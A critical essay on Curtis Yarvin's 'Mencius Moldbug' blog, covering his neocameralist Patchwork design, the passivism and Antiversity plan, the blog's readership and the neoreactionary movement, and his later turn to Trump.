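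In a comment thread at Econlib (2009), the reader Devin Finbarr warned that private government would bring back coups and civil wars. He thought the existing system's one major advantage was that soldiers agreed on whom to obey. Moldbug replied that "technology obviates loyalty", a claim on which his whole design depends. Even the sympathetic blogger Anomaly UK wrote in *Checked Power* (2016) that shareholders' voting rights in a sovereign company "absolutely" require the weapon locks.

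The cryptography protecting the key is sound, but soldiers still hold the guns, and a competent armourer could replace the firing mechanism. The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but those are a few thousand complicated devices under heavy guard, while a rifle is a simple machine. Anyone who stole enough pieces of the key would also gain control of the whole army at once. Moldbug's best reply is that conspirators would have to convert thousands of weapons in secret before they moved. That would make a coup harder, but the owners would still need loyal soldiers.

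### Can the owners control the Delegate?

The keys help only if the owners know when to use them. Moldbug argues that if some other structure ran companies better, its inventors would already have driven joint-stock companies out of business. But those companies compete under a state's laws. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* objects that a chief executive is not sovereign and works under heavy constraints. Shareholders who suspect fraud can sue, and outside auditors check the accounts, but in a realm the Delegate runs the courts and can arrest the auditors.

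Even with those protections, shareholders are often weak. Anomaly UK (2016), in *Actually Existing Capitalism*, reports that several people had objected to neocameralism by arguing that managers already run companies for their own benefit. Slobodian (2026), in *Tech oligarchs hack the firm gain near total authority*, writes that SpaceX's stock market flotation gave Elon Musk almost complete control. A defender can answer that founders have a reason to give shareholders power, because investors will pay less for shares in a company whose boss they cannot remove, but investors still bought shares in SpaceX. Moldbug makes the owners' task harder by abolishing the board of directors, so thousands of anonymous strangers would have to organise a majority themselves.

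He considers the chartered companies of the colonial era the closest precedents, though each was subject to a real sovereign. The East India Company ruled Bengal during the famine of 1770. Warren Hastings, its governor there, later reported that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, although he estimated that a third of the people had died. Parliament eventually restrained the Company, which no one could do to a realm.

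Neocameralism solves one problem of monarchy, the incompetent heir. But Moldbug still calls a realm "a modified version of monarchy" and defends it with the arguments of Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century champion of the divine right of kings. Alexander's complaint in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* about switching between kings and companies therefore applies to Patchwork too.

### What protects the residents

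Residents sign a contract with the realm. They promise to behave, and the realm promises to protect them and let them leave with their property. Moldbug admits nobody can enforce the realm's promises, and tells the imaginary Delegate that her residents are "as ants in your kitchen". He expects her to keep those promises because a realm that broke them would lose its residents and attract no new ones.

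Whether seizing residents' property would profit the state's owners depends on how many residents can leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state earns $5 billion a year from its residents. At a discount rate of 5%, it is worth $5 billion ÷ 0.05, or $100 billion, to its owners. The Delegate considers seizing $20 billion of the residents' property. If 30% of them leave and income falls in proportion, the state loses $30 billion in value, so the owners lose $10 billion overall. If only 10% can leave, the state loses $10 billion in value, and the owners gain $10 billion overall.

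In general, seizing an amount *S* is profitable when *S* > *qV*, where *V* is the value of the state and *q* is the fraction of residents who leave. In this example, the break-even point is 20%. Impatient owners are more dangerous because they value future revenue less. At a discount rate of 10%, the same state is worth only $50 billion, so the seizure is profitable even if 30% of residents leave.

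The Delegate also doesn't have to treat everyone alike. She could treat engineers well because they might move, and exploit residents who are too old or too ill to leave, or whom no other realm would admit. Competition protects people only to the extent that they can leave and the realm would lose money if they did. This is a bigger problem for Patchwork than the locks, because it remains even if every machine works.

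Patri Friedman, who promotes floating towns as a way to create new countries, writes in an essay in the Cave Complex reader that government has "very high customer lock-in", because moving to another country is expensive and means losing emotional ties. Moldbug can fairly reply that small states make moving easier. Someone who moved from San Francisco to an independent Berkeley could keep the same friends and perhaps the same job.

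A realm could also close its borders. Moldbug answers that this would wreck property values, and he compares North Korea with South Korea. *Reading Moldbug*, a blog post summarising his "Why I Am Not a Libertarian", found that reply unpersuasive. The Korean comparison shows that a prison state is poor, but a ruler whose people are already leaving must choose between imprisoning them and losing them. East Germany had lost nearly three million people when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the regime lasted another 28 years. Millions of Congolese died under King Leopold II of Belgium, who owned the Congo outright from 1885 to 1908 and grew rich on rubber that his agents extracted by taking hostages and killing.

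Realms might collude instead, for example by agreeing not to admit each other's emigrants. Between about 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google and other technology companies agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle the resulting lawsuit. They did this in a country with competition law, which Patchwork would lack. Tens of thousands of realms would find it harder to keep such a deal than a handful of companies did. But because the shares are anonymous, an investor could own several neighbouring realms without others knowing, and would profit if those realms stopped competing.

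Owners might not want profit at all. A church or a foreign government could buy a majority of the shares. When Musk made his offer for Twitter in 2022, he said that he did not care about the economics. Moldbug would answer that such owners lose money as residents leave, but this again depends on residents being able to leave.

### People who cannot support themselves

Moldbug admits that some people would cost any realm more than they brought in. He calls them wards if they cannot earn a living, have no guardian and no other patch will take them. He estimates that San Francisco would have a few thousand at most. He first proposes turning them into biodiesel for the city's buses, then writes "Okay, just kidding" and explains that nobody would want to live in a city with such buses.

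He then says he is looking for "a humane alternative to genocide", which would remove these people from society as mass murder would, but without the moral stigma. He proposes sealing each ward permanently in a solitary cell with a virtual-reality system, where the ward could lead an imaginary life and perhaps do manual work by remote control.

The biodiesel is plainly a joke, and Moldbug brings it back in the next post with cigar-chomping shareholders. In that post he also says that he writes for fun and deliberately presents his ideas in the least appealing way. His authorised archive warns readers not to take everything literally. It compares him with Daniel Defoe, who pretended to call for the destruction of his own religious minority in the pamphlet *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*.

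But Moldbug never withdraws his proposal for the cells. He calls them drastic and thinks charity would make them unnecessary, yet he compares their cost with that of prisons and suggests using them on a much larger scale in poor countries. The joke also does not resolve the underlying problem, since his stated objection to killing the wards is that it would put off paying customers.

His serious answer is charity. Any person or organisation could adopt a ward and would have a parent's authority over him. To pay for good works, Moldbug would give charities shares or bonds in the realm. For example, he would replace the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research, with securities paying the same amount, about $30 billion a year. The institutes could keep or sell these securities, as the manifesto had proposed for pensioners.

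This would spare researchers a yearly fight over money. But a child born blind the year after the handout would have no shares. Voting shares would also give charities and pensioners, many of them residents, the control that Moldbug wanted to reserve for outside investors. Bonds would avoid this because they carry no votes, but bondholders would depend on a debtor that no court could force to pay.

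### Peace between realms

Moldbug drew the idea for Patchwork from politically divided places where civilisation flourished, such as ancient Greece, medieval Italy, Europe before 1914 and China in its Spring and Autumn period. However, Macedon conquered the Greeks, and the Chinese states fought one another until one had conquered the rest in 221 BC. Moldbug concedes that such systems have been unstable, but he thinks profit-seeking owners would be easier to deter than kings or voters, because war is rarely profitable.

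There would be no world government, but realms would occasionally vote on rules for the atmosphere and the oceans. Yarvin tells the losing side to go along even if the majority adopts carbon limits he considers absurd. To stop realms from merging into one state, each would promise its residents to stay independent, though nobody could enforce that promise either.

### "A Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations"

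In *Patchwork*, Moldbug admits to "ducking as usual the problem of getting from here to there". He took up that problem in *A gentle introduction to Unqualified Reservations* (Moldbug, 2009), a series of eleven posts that ran from January to November 2009.

The archive recommends A Gentle Introduction to readers with technical backgrounds, and it gives the red pill more prominence than the Open Letter did. The Open Letter started from puzzles a progressive would recognise, while in A Gentle Introduction Moldbug treats accepted history as a faulty system that readers should test against the original documents. He argues that modern engineering and pre-democratic political thought lead to the same conclusions.

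Yarvin begins with the American Revolution, contrasting the Declaration of Independence with the reply by Thomas Hutchinson, the exiled royal governor of Massachusetts. Hutchinson denied that Britain had planned any tyranny and argued that the rebel leaders had wanted independence first and found their grievances afterwards. He also asked how slaveholders could declare that all men were equal. A later part treats the Civil War similarly.

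Reading the losing side is good practice, and few Americans have read a loyalist argument, but the losers' documents need checking too. In a 1769 letter, Hutchinson wrote that the colonies must have "an abridgment of what are called English liberties", which is close to what his enemies accused him of wanting. The Cathedral had not suppressed his side of the story, either. The Harvard historian Bernard Bailyn published a sympathetic biography of him in 1974, which won a National Book Award.

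### Passivism and the Antiversity

The last posts set out a three-step plan: become worthy, accept power, rule. Laurel quotes it at length in *Taking Authority*. Before starting, the reader must adopt passivism, the complete renunciation of official power. Moldbug forbids assassination and terrorism, and also lawsuits, demonstrations, campaign donations and Facebook campaigns.

Yarvin's practical argument for passivism is that right-wing activism usually fails, and that when it succeeds the result may be another Hitler. His moral argument is that reactionaries who deny that anyone has a right to political power should not claim a share of it themselves. The Open Letter had also rejected violence and elections, mostly as bad tactics, and passivism turns that advice into a rule.

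To become worthy, reactionaries would build the Antiversity, a rival to the universities. It could stay silent on any question, but it could publish only what it had established as true. Where several coherent views existed, it would have to present the best version of each. Moldbug had already sketched parts of it, including Revipedia and Resartus. Revipedia would copy Wikipedia and let experts and opponents revise the copy. Resartus would put disputes such as global warming or the Kennedy assassination through a kind of public trial.

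Once people trusted the Antiversity, it would write a plan of about a hundred pages for a new government. Americans would decide collectively whether they wanted it. If they did, the new rulers would take over and the Antiversity would go back to giving advice.

Laurel admires the plan but doubts much of it. He asks why power should go to people who have given it up, and why officials would obey a new set of thinkers if they believed the old ones only because it suited them. He notes that Moldbug skipped the post that should have described the Antiversity in detail, and that the final post returned to propaganda and electioneering. Laurel would keep the search for truth and drop the plan to transfer power.

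That would remove the Antiversity's worst problem, which is that an institution that everyone expected to write the next constitution would face the same temptations as the Cathedral. Moldbug does not explain what would keep it honest.

The transfer would require Americans to act together one last time, using the political voice that Patchwork abolishes. Moldbug thought this possible. In *Patchwork* he imagines Sarah Palin winning the presidency in 2012 on a promise to suspend every other institution and rule as a dictator, and he expects Washington would obey her. *Reading Moldbug* mentions founding private cities as a smaller start, since their rules could be set before anyone took power. But a private city remains subject to its host country's laws. Honduras allowed one called Próspera, then repealed the law that allowed it in 2022.

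A national transfer is also difficult because it would require a president who had just gained total power to issue shares to strangers, then fit her own army's weapons with locks that let those strangers dismiss her.

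## How the blog was written, who read it and how it ended

Moldbug wrote so much that many readers probably never reached the weapon locks or the Antiversity. According to Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, he published more than a million words under the pen name, nearly twice as many as *War and Peace*.

### Jokes, orders and old books

The first part of the Open Letter is typical of the blog. On his way to questioning progressivism, Moldbug discusses David Mamet, the fonts in Barack Obama's campaign and the political parties of Angola. He orders readers to visit a conservative website, observe its "atrocious graphic design" and then hit the back button. He also describes how a heart specialist who came to see his newborn daughter made a remark about George W. Bush to put the parents at ease. He uses this apparent digression to show that educated people recognise one another by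 their politics.

He also uses jokes to make arguments. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he lists what passivism forbids, putting suicide bombs next to press releases and lynching next to campaign contributions. A passivist, he adds, "would rather drink his own piss, than shift public opinion". The list is funny because the items don't belong together, but Moldbug wants readers to accept that they do, and the humor may keep them from questioning it.

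*my main mad man mencius moldbug on a roll* (What's Wrong with the World, 2009) calls another passage a masterpiece of "indirection". In it, Moldbug pretends to design a hereditary nobility for America, starting with the rule that one noble parent makes a child noble. He reveals that the nobles are the groups affirmative action favours only after the reader has agreed that privilege by birth is absurd. He doesn't mention that, for most of American history, the people with legal privileges by birth were white.

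Many of his comparisons come from engineering. In the manifesto he writes that his CPU "practically has a permanent open socket to the Mises Institute", and in the Open Letter he warns that "one bad variable will bust your whole proof". This was a friendly way to talk to programmers about politics, but it also made the arguments sound more exact than they were, since nobody can measure the W-force.

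Yarvin invented words constantly and replaced them when he found better ones. He first called the Townies Vaisyas, after the Hindu merchant caste, and in the blog's first months he called believers in Universalism "ultracalvinists". The vocabulary saved space in a very long blog, but it also built in his conclusions. For example, a reader who calls the universities "the Cathedral" already partly accepts that they preach.

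Long extracts from forgotten authors fill many posts, and "Read Old Books" became one of the blog's slogans. In *On Maine and Moldbug*, Shylock Holmes (2016) reports finding the origins of some of the blog's ideas in *Popular Government*, an attack on democracy by the Victorian jurist Henry Sumner Maine. He also explains the slogan, saying that people who read what everyone else reads will probably think what everyone else thinks. That is good advice, but Moldbug mostly recommended old books that agreed with him. Other old books took the opposing side, including John Stuart Mill's defence of representative government, published 24 years before Maine's attack on it.

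### "Add your own salt"

The archive's editor took his warning about irony from Moldbug, who wrote that Daniel Defoe "expects you to add your own salt". The editor adds that readers who forget the salt will end up confused.

Defoe is an awkward model. Some churchmen took his pamphlet seriously and liked it, and the government put him in the pillory. But Defoe was impersonating his enemies, whereas Moldbug usually exaggerated opinions he really held, including the view that democracy should be abolished.

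An essay in the journal boundary 2, reprinted at length in Never Yet Melted's *Moldbug Update* (2020), complains that Yarvin's irony and "Carlylean bombast" often made it hard to tell what he meant seriously. It describes him as one of the first writers to discover how useful this ambiguity was to reactionaries. An author who might be joking can later disown any sentence and say that critics missed the joke.

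A fair way to judge whether Moldbug was joking is to remove the joke and see whether an argument remains. The biodiesel proposal in *Patchwork* passes as a joke because he withdraws it at once and nothing else depends on it, but his statements on slavery and race don't, because he argued for them at length and told readers which books to consult.

### How many readers?

Moldbug found an audience among libertarians within weeks. By 29 June 2007 the economist Arnold Kling had quoted several of his posts at length on the blog EconLog. Kling liked the idea of treating a political belief as a religion and applied it to environmentalism, which he thought was spreading easily because the law doesn't keep it out of public life as it does ordinary religions. His commenters joked that Unqualified Reservations must be the secret blog of Bryan Caplan, Kling's co-blogger and a well-known critic of voters.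 One of them, TGGP, hoped that more people would visit because he felt "a bit overwhelmed" arguing with Moldbug in the comments, so the blog probably had few regular commenters.

The archive cannot show how small the readership was, because its editor removed the comments at Moldbug's request. Moldbug left only hints about traffic. In April 2008 he wrote that Stuff White People Like, a satirical site about educated liberals, had attracted "roughly 100 times UR's traffic in a tenth the time". He gave no traffic figures for either site, and the "tenth" was closer to a quarter, since that site was about three months old and his own was about a year old. The remark shows only that he knew he was not popular. In 2009 he reported that he had received no hostile messages in more than two years of blogging. He credited passivism, but a small and friendly readership would explain it just as well.

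The best figure comes from LessWrong's 2012 survey, in which 30 of 1,195 respondents (2.5%) identified as reactionary or "Moldbuggian". LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Moldbug used to comment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, cited the figure to deny that Moldbug was popular there. He thought a few readers had followed Moldbug from the older blog, and he accused journalists of pretending otherwise because it suited their stories about Silicon Valley.

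Yudkowsky was right about followers, although the respondents chose to take part and may not represent the whole forum. But Moldbug also had readers who did not follow him. A contributor to LessWrong's *Rationality Quotes May 2012* (2012) quoted his passage on wearing false beliefs as a badge. Elsewhere on the forum, people who rejected his politics said he had introduced them to thinkers from the losing side of history, or had shown them that a political philosophy without democracy could make sense. Others complained that he couldn't get started in under a thousand words. The group blog More Right, which Michael Anissimov helped to run, took its name from LessWrong. The overlap with Moldbug's audience was a small part of the forum.

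### Why programmers and libertarians liked him

Omniorthogonal attributes the wish for something simpler than politics to what it calls board-game thinking, a taste for systems with clear rules. Libertarians choose the market, rationalists choose objectivity and neoreactionaries choose a single ruler. These ideas contradict one another, yet people moved easily between the groups, and the essay takes this as evidence that the simplicity attracted them more than the content. But people also move between groups because they have friends in both, and these groups shared a city and a profession.

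Libertarians also had a more direct route to neocameralism. Rothbard had wanted private firms to replace the police and the courts. If those firms competed to sell protection, each district would end up with one firm, because guarding a whole district is cheaper than guarding scattered houses. Customers could then no longer switch firms without moving. The firm would make the rules for its territory and charge everyone in it, which would make it a government with shareholders. Several LessWrong readers described neocameralism as where Rothbard's system would naturally end up.

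If that is right, a libertarian could take it as a reason to give up on Rothbard. One LessWrong reader pointed out that a minimal state could break up the local monopolies before they became rulers. Moldbug's followers accepted the monopolies and kept only the right to leave.

He also benefited from having few serious opponents. Almost nobody tried to answer his arguments, so his readers could believe they were unanswerable.

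### How the readership became a movement

In 2010 Kling called Moldbug and similar bloggers "neo-reactionaries". Two years later Nick Land published *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave the movement its other name. Land had taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s and then moved to Shanghai. *The Dark Enlightenment* starts from the question of how to keep a sovereign power from "devouring society", and Land finds democratic answers ridiculous.

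In *The Darkness Before the Right*, MacDougald summarizes Land's essay, which he puts at more than 27,000 words. Land argues that politicians cannot plan past the next election and that parties compete by promising voters public money, so the state keeps growing despite occasional, temporary shrinkage. He would therefore appoint a national chief executive and leave citizens only the right to go elsewhere. MacDougald answers that authoritarian governments do not seem any more stable than democracies, and that top tax rates, executive pay and union membership have not moved left as the theory requires.

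Most of the essay summarises Moldbug and comments on him, but Land wanted something else from autocracy. Moldbug hoped for safe streets and competent officials, while Land doesn't want anyone to stop capitalism, which he sees as an inhuman process that will eventually produce machines more intelligent than people and dispense with humanity. He uses "the Cathedral" to mean all political attempts to hold capitalism back. Eruditorum Press notes that Land uses the word "I" only once in the essay and never says that Moldbug is right.

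Scott Alexander did more to explain the ideas to outsiders. In March 2013 he published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell" on his blog Slate Star Codex. People had been telling him that they couldn't work out what the reactionaries believed and that nobody would summarize it for them, so he wrote a summary, making the strongest case he could although he disagreed with most of it. His rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, followed in October. Other neoreactionaries replied, but Moldbug never answered it in detail, which disappointed readers who had hoped for a debate.

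By early 2014 the movement had reading lists for newcomers. One listed four "major works": the Open Letter, Land's essay, a book by Bryce Laliberte and Alexander's summary. Alexander opposed the movement, but his summary was one of its standard introductions, perhaps because Yarvin's own writing was so long.

In Slate Star Codex's *OT31* (2015), Alexander banned the word "neoreaction" from his blog's comments, partly because no two people agreed on what it meant. He said he had first met far-right ideas through the neoreactionaries and had passed their view of the right on to his readers, and that he now considered that emphasis a mistake.

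Estimates of the movement's size differ widely. Omniorthogonal described it in 2015 as a major movement with "an incalculable number of websites", already splitting into factions. About ten years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* calls it "stillborn" and puts it at a few hundred people who spent too much time online. Both could be true, since a few hundred people can run many websites. Alexander adds that, just before the American right turned to populism, the neoreactionaries wanted a competent elite to rule ordinary people.

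### "America is a communist country"

Moldbug's last well-known essay, *Technology, communism and the Brown Scare*, came out in September 2013. It discusses the case of Pax Dickinson, who had just lost his job as technology chief of the website Business Insider over offensive tweets (Moldbug, 2013). The "Brown Scare" is Moldbug's name for the hunt for fascists in American life, by analogy with the Red Scares over communism.

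Yarvin asks how to tell whether a country has a problem with witches. He argues that if witches had power, anyone who accused them would suffer for it, and few people would dare. Where witch-hunting is a safe career and a popular hobby, the witches must be harmless. He says people in America hunt racists and fascists at no risk to themselves, and concludes that the racists and fascists have no power.

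The test shows who is stronger at the moment, but not that the weaker side would stay harmless if left alone. Police officers are usually safe when they arrest burglars, yet burglary is still a real problem. The test also implies, oddly, that communists were powerless in the years after 1947, when thousands of Americans lost their jobs over suspected communist ties. Moldbug would answer that Joseph McCarthy ended in disgrace, but most of the people who lost their jobs had nothing to do with McCarthy and did not get them back when he fell.

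The essay's main claim is that "America is a communist country". Moldbug says this is true on every interpretation except those invented to make it look idiotic. Eruditorum Press points out that he never considers the most obvious interpretation, that the country follows Karl Marx's ideas, and never mentions Marx in the essay. Private owners held most of the country's businesses in 2013, which ought to count against the claim, but Moldbug's exception lets him dismiss any interpretation that would make it false.

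### Three dates for the end

Moldbug posted only five more times after that essay, by Eruditorum Press's count. He had been most productive between 2007 and 2010. His other project, Urbit, was taking up more of his time. In a statement published by Urbit, Yarvin says he worked on it full-time, alone and with his own money, from 2002 to 2013. In 2013 he founded a company, Tlon, to develop Urbit, and Tlon took outside investors.

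Sources date the end of the blog to 2013, 2014 or 2016, depending on which event they count. The Verge's *Alt-right darling Mencius Moldbug wanted to destroy democracy* says Yarvin updated it regularly for about six years, which puts the end of regular posting in about 2013. Distributed Web of Care dates the Moldbug writings from 2007 to 2014, which includes the occasional later posts before the blog went quiet. Yarvin officially closed the blog in April 2016 with a short notice, Unqualified Reservations' *Coda* (2016), which he began by admitting that it was "long past time".

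He writes there that "UR has completed its mission" but doesn't say what the mission was. He sends new readers to the Kindle editions and admits there is "quite a solid case for taking the blue pill". His last puzzle is that "democracy" makes anything sound good, even a "democratic giraffe", while "politics" makes anything sound bad, though he thinks the two words describe the same thing.

They are closer to justice and litigation. A country can hardly have justice without lawsuits. People admire justice and dislike lawsuits because suing is the unpleasant work of getting it, but they don't conclude from this that courts are a fraud.

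### LambdaConf

That spring Yarvin was also at the centre of a dispute over LambdaConf, a programming conference in Colorado. The organisers had accepted his talk after a review in which the judges did not see speakers' names. Some attendees threatened to withdraw because of what he had written about slavery, and campaigners pressured the sponsors. Slate Star Codex pointed its readers to an opposing campaign.

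His defenders argued that a technical conference should judge talks on their technical merit, which is what blind review is for. His critics replied that people also go to conferences to meet colleagues and find work, and that black programmers had good reason to object to a speaker who had called slavery "natural and healthy". Blind review can show that the talk was good, but not whether the critics were right to object to the speaker.

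Yarvin responded that he had written as Moldbug out of curiosity about ideology, and he wrote in his own name that he was not Mencius Moldbug. His irony had always allowed him to make this kind of disavowal. But in a Reddit Q&A the same year, he defended Urbit and the blog as two halves of one mission, to break up the monopolies that control the internet and to take democracy out of politics.

### Reprints and readers in power

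The authorised archive sells e-books of the main series with the editor's footnotes, and Yarvin receives the royalties. Princeton University Library keeps copies of the Open Letter and the Brown Scare essay in a collection of digital publications. The archive's editor recommends the posts on Thomas Carlyle to advanced students. According to boundary 2, people often turn Moldbug into memes and cite him as an ancestor of the alt-right, but mostly do not read him.

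Some of his readers became powerful, though his influence on them is easy to exaggerate. *Technofascism* (2026) claims that Peter Thiel "had spent years funding a blogger named Curtis Yarvin". But Thiel's venture fund invested in Tlon, Yarvin's software company, when Yarvin had nearly given up blogging. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, but he did not mention Moldbug, and a libertarian could have reached that conclusion without reading him.

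The link to JD Vance is firmer. In a 2021 podcast interview, Vance mentioned Yarvin while arguing that Donald Trump, if he returned to office, should fire every mid-level civil servant and replace them with "our people". Yarvin had proposed in a 2012 talk to "retire all government employees". But Moldbug's reset would have replaced the elected politicians as well. Filling government jobs with the winner's supporters is closer to the patronage system that American reformers abolished in the nineteenth century.

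### "Moldbug Sold Out"

Yarvin's support for Trump started an argument about the old posts. In 2025 the journalist Cathy Young published a hostile profile of Yarvin, and his fans replied that he had answered her objections years before. For example, they said that shareholders could dismiss a dictator who went mad. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander agreed that the blog had given this answer, but asked what use it was when Trump had no shareholders.

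Alexander mostly quotes Moldbug as evidence. Moldbug had written that a dictator who rises through a political party sits on top of "a pyramid of criminals" and has to use violence because some other gangster always wants his job. He described fascism as reaction "laced with cancerous tumors of democracy", and said that one drop of sewage turns a barrel of wine into sewage. He intended passivism partly as "Hitler prevention". Alexander lists sixteen conditions that Moldbug set for a sound reactionary government and finds that Trump's meets none of them.

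He also attacks the comparison Yarvin now uses most, that Apple is a monarchy and makes better laptops than a government department would. The state stops a company's boss from robbing the shareholders, but nobody has the same power over a president. Moldbug knew this when he proposed locks on the weapons.

The score of zero out of sixteen is less damning than it sounds, because the list includes both a shareholder-controlled company and a stable royal dynasty, two designs that Moldbug never managed to combine. Another condition is that nobody writes hostile articles about reactionary blogs. Yarvin's defenders can also cite *Patchwork*, where he imagined Sarah Palin winning an election and then ruling as a dictator, as evidence that even in 2008 he did not always insist on waiting for the Antiversity.

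Moldbug taught that a reactionary should submit to whoever is in power, and Yarvin once endorsed Joe Biden, tongue in cheek. Alexander considers the excuse that Yarvin supports Trump in the same spirit, but doubts it, because no rule of submission required Yarvin to start mocking his political opponents on X. Alexander thinks it more likely that Yarvin despaired of the country and settled for a chance of getting part of what he wanted. A change of mind would also be a respectable answer, but Alexander had not seen Yarvin explain when he changed his mind or why the old warnings no longer apply.
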